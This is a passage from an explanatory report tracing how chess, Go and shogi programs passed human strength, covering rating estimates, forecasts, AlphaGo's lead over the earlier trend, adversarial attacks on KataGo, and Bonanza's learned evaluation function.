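| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | 2915 ± 200 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2005 | Hydra | 3160 ± 115 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | 2905 ± 165 |
| 2015 | Jonny | 2970 ± 110 |

Regan concludes that the early ratings were basically right, and his estimates for Belle and HiTech agree closely with them. He also thinks grandmaster level was within reach before Deep Thought, since his estimate for Cray Blitz in 1986 is 2605 ± 315. In 2009, Pocket Fritz played about as accurately on a phone as Deep Blue had in 1997.

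The error bars are too wide to show whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov in 1997. It could have been playing anywhere from 2660 to 3040, which is from well below his strength to well above it. By this measure, Deep Blue played no better when it won in 1997 than when it lost in 1996. The estimates for Kasparov's play in the two matches were 2610 ± 235 and 2585 ± 260, and both ranges end at 2845, just short of his peak rating. He may have played below his best in both matches, or Deep Blue may have given him unusually hard problems, and the method mostly doesn't measure that difficulty.

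Regan finds that progress slows over time. His estimates rise by 730 points in the 19 years from Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue in 1997, but by only 120 in the 18 years from Deep Blue to Jonny, while the top ratings on the Swedish list rose by more than 900. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from Regan's method. Regan says that it measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing players before 3100, so an engine that finds a better move than Rybka's choice may be rated lower for it. The Swedish list overstates progress, because engines gain more against each other than against people. Progress in playing strength probably slowed, but by much less than Regan's estimates imply.

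### What the experts expected

In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion, and he answered "Ridiculous!", according to the translation in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. The people building the machines were divided. In 1990 Berliner and three colleagues reported on a large set of games between versions of their own programs. They noted that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated how much programs would improve, and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship play in the foreseeable future.

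The Deep Thought team published the opposite forecast in the same year. They projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), and more than 30 in critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell was an author of both papers.

The higher forecast seems to assume that each extra ply of search adds about 200 points, as Ken Thompson, who built Belle, had found. A later experiment showed the gain shrinking beyond seven plies. On a chart Moravec published in 1998, Deep Thought II searched 11 plies and was rated near 2700. Three or four more plies at 200 points each would give 3300 to 3500. But the same chart shows Deep Blue at 13 plies with a rating of only 2700 to 2750, far below the roughly 3100 that Thompson's rule would predict.

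Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections. It became good enough to beat the champion within seven years, which is hard to reconcile with Berliner's pessimism, but its rating was far below 3400. Berliner's forecast assumed that the programs' chess knowledge would stay the same, but designers kept working on their evaluation functions. How much of the later gain came from knowledge rather than search is a separate question.

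A cruder method, adding 50 points a year to Deep Thought's 1988 rating of 2552, would have done better than either paper. It would have put a machine at Kasparov's peak rating in 1994, three years early. This supports the gradual reading, because the long trend gave a usable forecast when specialists disagreed about the mechanism. Experts could still misjudge the end of the crossing shortly before it happened. In autumn 2003 Sonas accepted that computers had caught up with the top grandmasters but was not convinced that they would "zoom past" them, and less than two years later Hydra beat Adams decisively.

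### Humans and engines together

In the years around when engines overtook humans, a person using an engine could beat either a person or an engine alone. Kasparov popularised the idea in June 1998 with a match in León against Veselin Topalov in which both men consulted computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and engines. The field included grandmasters with their own engines.

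Human judgement remained useful longest in slow games. At correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, *The Kibitzer* (2003) judged a skilful human still definitely stronger than a computer. The value of a human partner must have fallen as engines improved, since the person helps only by overruling the engine when it is wrong. It is hard to say exactly when that value disappeared, but teams of humans and engines were still winning eight years after Deep Blue beat the world champion.

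### After 2006

The largest jump in the Swedish series came after engines had crossed human level. Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, the top rating rose by 303 points, from 2935 to 3238. AI Impacts counts this as four years of progress at once, in a series that otherwise rose regularly from 1984 to 2018. New hardware explains part of the jump, because the average program gained about 120 points when the testers changed computers. Most of the rest came from one new engine, Rybka 3. Other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a large jump.

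One engine's gain of about 180 points is relevant to the view that engines crossed the human range suddenly. Deep Thought was 299 points below Kasparov's peak rating, so a jump of that size in 1988 would have covered more than half the distance in a year. Nothing about the human range prevented such a jump, and engines happened to make their biggest one after they had passed that range. However, a 180-point lead on an engine-only list probably overstates the gain against people.

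Progress then came in spurts. The top rating on the Swedish list barely moved from 2008 to 2013, rose by 332 points in the next seven years, and gained only 13 from 2020 to 2023. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) records the neural network program Leela Chess Zero as the first to break 3600, with 3610 after 297 games. After more games, its rating fell to 3586 in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023). It was still first, but only four points ahead of Stockfish 16, with error bars of 30 to 50 points. In 40 games against each other, the two had scored 20 points each. Over the 39 years from the Super Constellation, the top rating had risen by 1,955 points, again about 50 a year.

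If 3586 were a human rating, the best human ever, rated 2882, could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against a player at that level. Nobody can check this, because strong players no longer play serious matches on level terms against the best engines. The tester Stefan Pohl has given up on comparing engine ratings with human ones and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. In December 2026 he fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 by definition, and the best development version he tested stood at 3920. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows Stockfish 18 within ten points of a rival engine, Reckless, on two lists for chess with shuffled starting positions.

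Stockfish still leads in head-to-head play. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it won the main engine championship for the twelfth season in a row after a 100-game final. But draws now hide much of the difference between the best engines. Of the 243,600 fast games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% were drawn, and White won most of the others.

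Draws have a large effect on ratings. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other strong engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score was 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Without the draws, its score would have been 87%, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points. An engine can therefore win a much larger share of decisive games and still gain little on the list.

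Progress is even harder to measure when engines have more time to think. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 227 rating points between September 2020 and January 2026 at the shortest time limit, but only 135 at the longest. With more time, strong engines make fewer mistakes that an even better engine could punish.

Draws also suggest how close chess ratings might be to their ceiling. If the January 2026 Stockfish drew 62% of its games against a perfect player, the same share as in Schröder's test, and lost the rest, it would score 31%, and the perfect player would be only about 140 points stronger. The true share of draws could be far lower, since the opponents in Schröder's test were far from perfect, and the ceiling would then be higher. But the recent flattening in ratings may be due as much to the rules of chess as to any slowdown in engine development.

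## Go: steady gains and the size of AlphaGo's jump

Go programs spent longer than chess programs at weak amateur level and much less time at professional level. For about three decades they improved slowly and fairly steadily, and most were built by one or two people. Then, in the two years from October 2015, successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo went from beating a lower-ranked professional to playing far better than any human. AlphaGo was clearly ahead of the earlier trend, with estimates of its lead ranging from about three years to more than ten, depending on the unit of measurement and how much of the gain one attributes to hardware.

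### The record to 2015

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. It estimated territory from each stone's influence on the points around it. Grace could not establish how well the program played. By 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, but that date relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

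The best early measurements come from the Ing Cup, a contest for Go programs that ran until 2000. The winner then played talented young players rated at about 6 dan, with a large handicap in the program's favour. Each success reduced the handicap for the next attempt. According to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup*, the top prize was more than a million US dollars.

The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records* lists some of these games. In 1988 the program Codan received 17 stones, but its author resigned, apparently forgetting that the scoring rules gave him 17 extra points. In 1989 a boy easily beat the program Goliath at the same handicap. By 1997 HandTalk could win two games out of three with 11 stones. A 6 dan player giving 11 stones should be an even match for a 6 kyu player, so computer-go.info puts HandTalk at about that level. By the same reckoning, Goliath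 was weaker than 12 kyu in 1989, and programs had gained at least six ranks in eight years. The gains were uneven, and Grace notes that the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during a different three-year period.

Other evidence from the period makes programs look weaker. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* put Go4++, which won the Ing Cup in 1999, at about 8 kyu, but added that programs are hard to rate because people quickly learn to exploit their mistakes. In 1998 the computer Go researcher Martin Müller gave the program The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won by six points, according to *handicap 29 prize*, a notice offering money to any program that could win from the same starting position. If the program was about 7 kyu and stones simply add up, Müller would have been at least 23 dan, on an amateur scale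 that stops at about 7 dan. His advantage over that program must have been much larger than the difference in their general skill.

According to computer-go.info, extra processing power barely helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had a good evaluation function for Go.

Monte Carlo tree search changed that in 2006. The program evaluates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how many it wins, rather than by scoring the position directly. It spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. The estimates become more accurate with more simulated games, and the work is easy to divide among many processors.

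Better ratings are also available from about this time, because programs began playing many games against people on the KGS server. Grace found that Zen, one of the strongest programs, gained close to one dan a year there from 2009. By 2011 or 2012 it played at around 5 dan, better than the great majority of club players. Progress then slowed, and in 2015 the best KGS rank of both Zen and its rival Crazy Stone was 6 dan.

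Grace's summary of the three decades, a gain of one stone a year, is rounded up slightly. Programs rose from 6 kyu in 1997 to 4 or 5 dan in 2012, a gain of nine or ten ranks in 15 years. Starting instead from the British estimate of 8 kyu in 1999 gives 11 or 12 ranks in 13 years. If the national and online ranks are comparable, programs therefore gained between 0.6 and 0.9 stones a year.

### Three matches

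Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, had won the European championship three years running when he played AlphaGo on 5–9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus some extra time. Fan won two of five faster, informal games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that no program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo's 8–2 record across the ten games corresponds to a rating lead of about 240 points, though ten games are too few to estimate the lead precisely.

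The public heard about the match only in late January 2016, when the paper came out. In March a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win, and he might well have beaten the October version. DeepMind rated that version at 3,144 and Lee was at about 3,500, so its expected score against him under the formula was roughly one point in nine games.

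In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in all three games of their match. The crossing times below are based on these dates. The date for first dan is an estimate, worked back from Zen's later rank at one dan a year.

| Stretch | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner to first amateur dan | before 1987 | about 2008 | more than 20 years |
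| First dan to 5 dan | about 2008 | 2011–12 | about 4 years |
| 5 dan to professional | 2011–12 | October 2015 | about 4 years |
| Professional to champion (Lee Sedol) | October 2015 | March 2016 | 5 months |
| Professional to champion (Ke Jie) | October 2015 | May 2017 | 19 months |
| Beginner to champion | before 1987 | May 2017 | more than 30 years |

Go programs took decades to cross the human range, as chess programs did, but they covered the last part much faster. Chess programs took 13 or 14 years to get from master level to champion level, and at least seven years to get there from grandmaster level. Go programs went from beating a professional to beating the best professional in less than two years.

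Part of the reason is that professional Go players are close together in strength. Computer-go.info counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, so a 2 dan professional is about two and a third stones weaker than a 9 dan. At the old pace of a stone a year, programs would have covered that distance in a little over two years. AlphaGo took between five and 19 months, which is between 1.5 and about six times the old pace.

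### Was the date a surprise?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a victory like the one over Fan Hui was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had said something similar to *Wired*. But Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, collected several more optimistic forecasts. Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, had said early in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that computers would pass humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

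The success of Yamashita's forecast weakly supports the gradual reading. The trend slowed after 2012, and as Brundage admits, anyone who had redone the forecast in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Programs had started to improve again before the public knew about AlphaGo. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had begun using neural networks. Facebook's darkforest had also used neural networks to gain two or three dan in a few months. Without DeepMind, programs would probably have reached champion level a few years later than they did.

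### How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend

AlphaGo kept improving after it beat Lee Sedol, and its later versions are harder to fit into the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. This number depends on the earlier rate of progress, which Christiano took to be about 200 Elo points a year in the September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky.

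The ratings come from DeepMind's own tournaments. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, extended these tournaments to the later versions of AlphaGo. Crazy Stone is the strongest earlier program in them.

| Program | Date | Rating | Gain | Gain in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
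| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

AlphaGo's gains came in stages rather than in a single leap. The first public version was about six years' progress ahead of Crazy Stone, and DeepMind then added another ten years' worth in two years. Nearly half of the total gain came after the match with Lee.

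Christiano put AlphaGo Zero, the last version, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to the faster hardware it played on, and after also allowing for self-play he arrived at seven to nine years. On further thought he settled on about ten, without breaking down the last adjustment.

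The starting date in this calculation looks wrong. In DeepMind's tables, the programs about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero are Zen and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If that was Christiano's baseline, the 16 years of progress took two years instead of five, and the lead before any deductions was about 14 years. The lead shrinks to 12 or 13 years if one counts from the estimated rating of a 4 or 5 dan program in 2012.

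The correction for self-play is also larger than it may appear. The AlphaGo Zero paper included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high". It left out Master's 60 wins against humans, so the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero come entirely from games between programs. The human games support only part of that gain. One would expect 60 wins in a row from a player at least 500 points stronger than the opposition, while Master's official rating is more than 1,300 points above Lee Sedol's.

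Stockfish's gain on a list of many engines was about 60% of its gain in self-testing. As a rough correction, reducing the 1,446 points in the same proportion removes about 580 and leaves AlphaGo Zero some 2,680 points above Crazy Stone, or 13.4 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the two years that had passed and Christiano's two years for hardware leaves a little over nine years. This is close to his final figure of ten because the corrections for the starting date and for self-play roughly cancel out.

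The rate of 200 points a year could be too high, which would make the lead longer. DeepMind's tournament also included GnuGo, a 5 kyu program whose methods predate Monte Carlo tree search. GnuGo was rated at 431, about 1,500 points below Crazy Stone, which was ten ranks stronger. A rank was therefore worth about 150 points, and programs had been gaining at most one rank a year. At 150 points a year, and with the same deductions, AlphaGo Zero's lead was about 13 years.

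### Stones or rating points

Christiano's first estimate was only half as large because he first counted in stones. The best programs of 2012 were at 4 or 5 dan, and AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger when it beat Fan Hui nearly four years later. One of those stones came from extra computing power, so AlphaGo was hardly ahead of a trend of one stone a year. The best humans were only another stone or two stronger, so he did not consider beating them a big break from the trend either. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed three of those to computing power and arrived at an estimate of about five years.

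Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, and asked what the history of chess would look like if people measured it by how many pawns an engine could give its opponent. He also wondered whether the professional grades were as close together in Elo as in stones. The eight stones surprised him. He would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could lose to Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

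Since Christiano's stones were really a fixed number of Elo points, his eight stones are not a prediction about handicap games. Real handicaps give a smaller lead, as one can see by adding up three steps:

- The single-machine version of AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the games. Under DeepMind's rules those four stones were worth only three extra moves, and a 77% score is worth about one rank more, so the gap was about four stones.
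- That version was rated level with Fan Hui, who by his grade was a little over two stones weaker than the top professionals.
- The recent handicap games with KataGo and FineArt put the best engines two or three stones above the top professionals.

In total, the strongest engines are eight or nine stones stronger than Crazy Stone was in 2015. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone was at most that large, since KataGo and FineArt have had years of further development. At one stone a year, a gain of that size would take eight or nine years. If AlphaGo Zero made it in two, it was six or seven years ahead of the trend, or three to five after subtracting two or three years for hardware.

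AlphaGo was therefore about four years ahead of trend measured in handicap stones, and nine or more measured in Elo. Neither unit is clearly the right one. Stones probably understate progress at the top, because even a near-perfect player cannot give a champion many stones. Elo differences measured between programs overstate it. Even the four-year figure is similar to the largest jump in chess ratings, which AI Impacts has put at four years of progress in one analysis and a bit over five in another.

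Yudkowsky also doubted the starting point. He called going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years "a HELL of a leap", and suspected that programs had earned the 5 dan rating under narrow conditions, such as fast games. If they were weaker than that rating, AlphaGo's jump was bigger.

The KGS ratings are more reliable than that suspicion implies. They came from many games against ordinary users, who had plenty of time to find a program's weaknesses. Grace reports general agreement that they measure strength well. But 6 dan on KGS may be further from professional level than it sounds. Computer-go.info treats a new professional as only a third of a stone stronger than an amateur 6 dan, but AlphaGo's handicap games suggest Crazy Stone was about four stones weaker than Fan Hui. So Yudkowsky was probably right that the leap was larger than the ranks suggest, even if the ranks were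 fair.

### What else changed at once

AlphaGo ran on much more hardware than its predecessors. Crazy Stone used 32 processors in DeepMind's tournament, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster. Writing just before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that the extra hardware explained a good deal of the jump. AlphaGo with a single GPU was rated at 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen.

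Brundage also concluded, more broadly, that if hardware alone could take one program from amateur to professional strength, humans may occupy a fairly narrow band in the range of possible skill. On this view, if DeepMind had begun the same project ten or twenty years later, with the hardware of that time, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

The figures support this less than they seem to. Going from one GPU to 280 raised AlphaGo's rating by 987 points, but 557 of those came from the second GPU, perhaps because the program's two main neural networks no longer had to share a chip. The increase from eight GPUs to 176 added only 250 points, or about one stone. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, and reached only 5 dan.

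Hardware used during play explains even less of the later gains. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four and won all 100 games of a match between them. By then DeepMind was using its computing power for training instead. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lie above even that trend.

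Team size also changed. Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi and several other leading programs as the work of individuals or pairs, and a few more as university projects. Facebook had one or two people on darkforest. Brundage puts the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, including experts on computer Go such as David Silver and Aja Huang. A team of that size does as much work in one year as a lone programmer does in 15 or 20. The team also had 160,000 games by strong KGS players to train the first version on.

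This fits Christiano's explanation that Go programs improved quickly because so few people had worked on them. Yudkowsky interprets the same facts differently. In a passage quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, "yet it broke trends on Go performance". AlphaGo's technical precursors arrived gradually, but a graph of playing strength would not have shown them.

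The two accounts are compatible. By 2015 most of the ingredients for a superhuman Go program existed, but nobody with enough money and people had put them together. The accounts lead to different expectations about AI because Christiano thinks valuable technologies rarely stay neglected this way.

Go also weakens the idea that outsiders would see a jump coming by watching what developers spend. The size of DeepMind's effort did not become public until more than three months after AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Outsiders could read papers from 2014 and 2015 on neural networks that predicted expert moves, some of them from DeepMind, but the best of those networks won only about one game in ten against Pachi, a 2 dan program. Progress may have looked much smoother to people inside the company. The public ratings cannot settle whether there was any discontinuity within DeepMind, a question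 raised on the page that quotes Yudkowsky, because they cover only the versions that DeepMind chose to show.

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, starting from random play. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It crossed the whole human range in a day and a half, but only after years of research into how to train such a program. The training time is therefore weak evidence of how long the next unsolved skill will take to develop.

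AlphaGo was many years ahead of the trend, but its lead over rival programs lasted perhaps two years because other groups could copy what DeepMind had published. Computer-go.info lists FineArt, a Chinese program, as the winner of an 18-program tournament in Tokyo in December 2017. By 2019 the open-source ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo had beaten ELF OpenGo.

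### Superhuman on average

A later experiment on KataGo complicates all these dates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for the move it would play in any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

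The first attack worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked that attack and trained a new attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo defends it. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, far more than it needs to beat any professional, the attacker still won 72%.

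The attacking program loses to amateurs. A 97% score against KataGo, one of the strongest engines in the world, would put its Elo rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while its results against amateurs would put it thousands of points lower. No single rating can describe such a player, because the Elo system assumes that someone who beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. Human experts have learned the program's strategy and can use it to beat several superhuman engines without a computer's help.

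KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that found new ways to beat them. One made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, where about 64 is enough for superhuman play. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

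Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions a move after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. They then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack still worked. They suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that trains only against itself may learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly all the games it plays but fails badly on rings.

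Despite these attacks, KataGo is as strong as its rating indicates against opponents who play normal Go, and the defences have made it harder to trick. The attackers could also consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, which no human opponent can do in a match. But a rating averages results over a pool of opponents, so it is a poor guide to the worst result that an informed opponent could inflict. Müller's win at 29 stones was an early example of such a result, against a much weaker program.

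The end date for Go therefore depends on what it means to be better than every human. Programs passed the best professionals at normal Go in 2016 or 2017. If the standard is that no human can beat the program regularly, even after studying its weaknesses, KataGo had not met it by May 2024, seven years after AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie.

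## Shogi: how programs passed the professionals

In shogi, two players each start with 20 pieces on a nine-by-nine board and try, as in chess, to trap the opponent's king. A player who captures a piece can later use a turn to place it on almost any empty square as their own.

Drops increase the number of moves a program has to consider. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 80 to 120 per position, more than in chess but fewer than in Go. Shogi also doesn't get simpler as pieces are captured. A chess program can look up perfect play once few pieces remain, but shogi has no such endgame databases, as Hoki and Kaneko note in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (2014). They add that being ahead in pieces matters less than in chess, especially late in the game, so a shogi program depends more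 on its evaluation function.

### From the first program to the Meijin

Takizawa and a research group wrote the first shogi program in late 1974, according to *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)* (Takizawa, 2019). Matsubara (2015) writes in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* that programs reached amateur dan level in the 1990s, high amateur dan level in the 2000s and professional level in the 2010s.

Exhibition games show how programs improved in the 2000s. A 5 dan professional lost to programs after giving a two-piece handicap in 2003, a rook in 2004 and only a bishop in 2005. Leading amateurs still won games without a handicap in 2006 and 2007, but programs beat two of them in 2008.

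In March 2007 a program called Bonanza played Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryūō, one of shogi's two most prestigious titles. Few people expected much of Bonanza, but *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013) describes a close game, which the program lost after missing a danger near the end.

The Information Processing Society of Japan then set out to beat a top professional. In April 2010 it sent the Japan Shogi Association a formal challenge, saying it had a program strong enough to face the Meijin, the holder of the other great title. In its reply, reprinted in TechWave (2010), the association said it admired the society's nerve and named Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading woman professional, as the first opponent. On 11 October Shimizu lost to Akara, a system in which four programs voted on each move.

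Shimizu was weaker than the men who play in the main professional tournaments, so beating her did not put programs level with them. Yamashita (2014), in *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis*, found that she had won 18% of 163 games against men, which corresponds to a rating about 260 points below theirs.

In January 2012 the association's president, Kunio Yonenaga, a retired former Meijin, lost to Bonkras, a program related to Bonanza. Bonanza's developer had advised him to open with an unusual king move that confuses such programs. Takizawa (2020), in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)*, thought the plan seemed to be working until partway through the game. The match was the first in the Denō-sen, a series between professionals and programs. Active professionals joined the series the next year.

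| Year | Human side | Program wins | Human wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | five professionals | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | five professionals | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | five professionals | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Satō, the reigning Meijin | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Shin'ichi Satō became the first active professional to lose to a program when Ponanza beat him on 30 March 2013. Ponanza also won all four games in 2016 and 2017.

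The programs scored 9.5 points out of 15 in the three team matches. That corresponds to a lead of about 95 rating points, but 15 games are too few to rule out that the two sides were equally strong. Preparation also mattered. Kōhei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version that December. In 2014 the organisers let the professionals practise against their opponents beforehand and barred developers from making further changes, but the programs still won four of the five games.

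Large computers made less difference in shogi than in chess. In 2013 GPS Shogi used about 700 computers to beat Hiroyuki Miura, who ranked second in the top league. But Tsutsukana ran on a single processor when it beat Funae the same month, and every program in the 2014 match ran on one six-core processor. Home computers therefore reached professional level perhaps a year after the largest systems, compared with nine to eleven years in chess.

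### When programs caught the best players

Kasparov played Deep Blue at about the time the best machines became as strong as he was. Shogi had no such match. Professionals needed the association's permission to play a program in public, and they expected payment, since they play for a living. The society had hoped to start its matches by March 2010, but sponsors were scarce during the recession.

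The society ended its project in 2015 without the match it had wanted. In his closing statement, Matsubara wrote that programs had caught up with the top professionals by February of that year, meaning that they were likely to win more games than they lost over a long series. He relied on a statistical analysis because no top professional had played a program since Watanabe in 2007. By "top professional" he meant someone who has held several major titles for years, a much higher standard than most of the Denō-sen players met.

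Programs may have passed the professionals slightly earlier, judging by ratings. On the website Shogi Club 24, the highest human rating was 3312 in 2012, and Ponanza reached 3453 in 2013. A 141-point lead gives an expected score of 69% for Ponanza. But these were fast games, and Yamashita estimates that leading professionals play about 150 points worse in quick televised games than in two-day title matches. With a longer time limit, Ponanza might not have been ahead in 2013.

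Floodgate, a server where programs play each other continuously, gives a second estimate. In June 2014 the program NineDayFever was rated 3316 there. To compare it with humans, Yamashita used a method similar to Regan's for chess, measuring the average size of each player's mistakes in professional games with two engines and converting the results to the Shogi Club 24 scale. Yoshiharu Habu, the strongest player of the previous 20 years, was rated 3246 in title matches using one engine and 3347 using the other. On these figures the best programs were level with Habu by mid-2014.

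The comparison is rough. Yamashita fitted the conversion to players rated 2700 or less and extended it to Habu. Floodgate's operators aligned its scale with Shogi Club 24's using only one program's 2007 rating, and seven years of games between engines may have inflated Floodgate's ratings since. Kaneko (2009), in *最近のコンピュータ将棋の技術背景とGPS将棋*, also warns that nobody knows what hardware most Floodgate programs use. Still, the ratings and the society's analysis agree to within about two years, and Habu had predicted in 1996 that a computer would beat him in 2015.

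Satō, the Meijin, finally played a program in 2017 because he had also won the Eiō, a newer tournament whose winner faced the best program. The date of that match therefore depended more on the tournament calendar than on when programs became strong enough to win it.

### How Bonanza learned to judge positions

Bonanza's author, Kunihito Hoki, was a chemist who studied how to control chemical reactions. He wrote the program in his spare time and released it free in June 2005, and it won the world computer championship in May 2006. He borrowed the search method used in chess, which considers every legal move. Many programmers had thought that shogi had too many moves for this, so a program had to pick out a few promising ones.

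His main innovation was in the evaluation function. Programmers had set its weights by hand, deciding for instance how many pawns a silver general next to the king was worth. Hoki, in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, instead fitted about 10,000 weights to 30,000 professional games and 30,000 games from Shogi Club 24. The aim was for the program to prefer the moves that strong players had chosen. Hoki and Kaneko write the quantity to minimise, leaving aside two correction terms, as

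J = Σ T(value of the expert's move − value of another legal move), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

The sum covers every other legal move in every position. T is close to 1 when the program scores the other move much higher than the expert's and close to 0 when the score is much lower. J is therefore roughly the number of moves that the program ranks above the expert's. With the value of a that Hoki and Kaneko chose, a move that scores 100 points (a little less than a pawn) above the expert's adds 0.94 to the sum, and one that scores 100 points below it adds 0.06.

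The fitting repeats three steps:

1. The program tries each legal move, follows any captures until the position settles, and evaluates the result.
2. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce J.
3. It moves each weight by one small fixed step in that direction, then searches again, because the new weights may change which replies look best.

One of the two correction terms fixes the total value of the piece types, since otherwise all the weights could grow without changing any decision. The other pulls rarely used weights towards zero, which stops the program from memorising its training games.

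In Hoki and Kaneko's experiments, learning roughly 61,000 weights raised the program's score against a fixed opponent from 11% to 59%, a gain of about 400 rating points. They then applied the method to more than 40 million weights, most of which describe a king together with two other pieces. At equal search depth, this version won about 80% of its games against a version without those features. Searching one ply deeper helped by about the same amount. Both results come from matches between versions of the same program, which tend to exaggerate gains.

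Even the largest version chose the expert's move in only 37% of new positions. It could still become stronger than the experts it imitated because it applied their judgement at the end of much longer calculations than those it had trained on.

Kaneko notes that a developer of the chess machine Deep Thought had already tried something similar, but had to specify how much better each expert move should score. The designers of its successor, Deep Blue, set most weights by hand.

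### Did publishing the code speed up progress?

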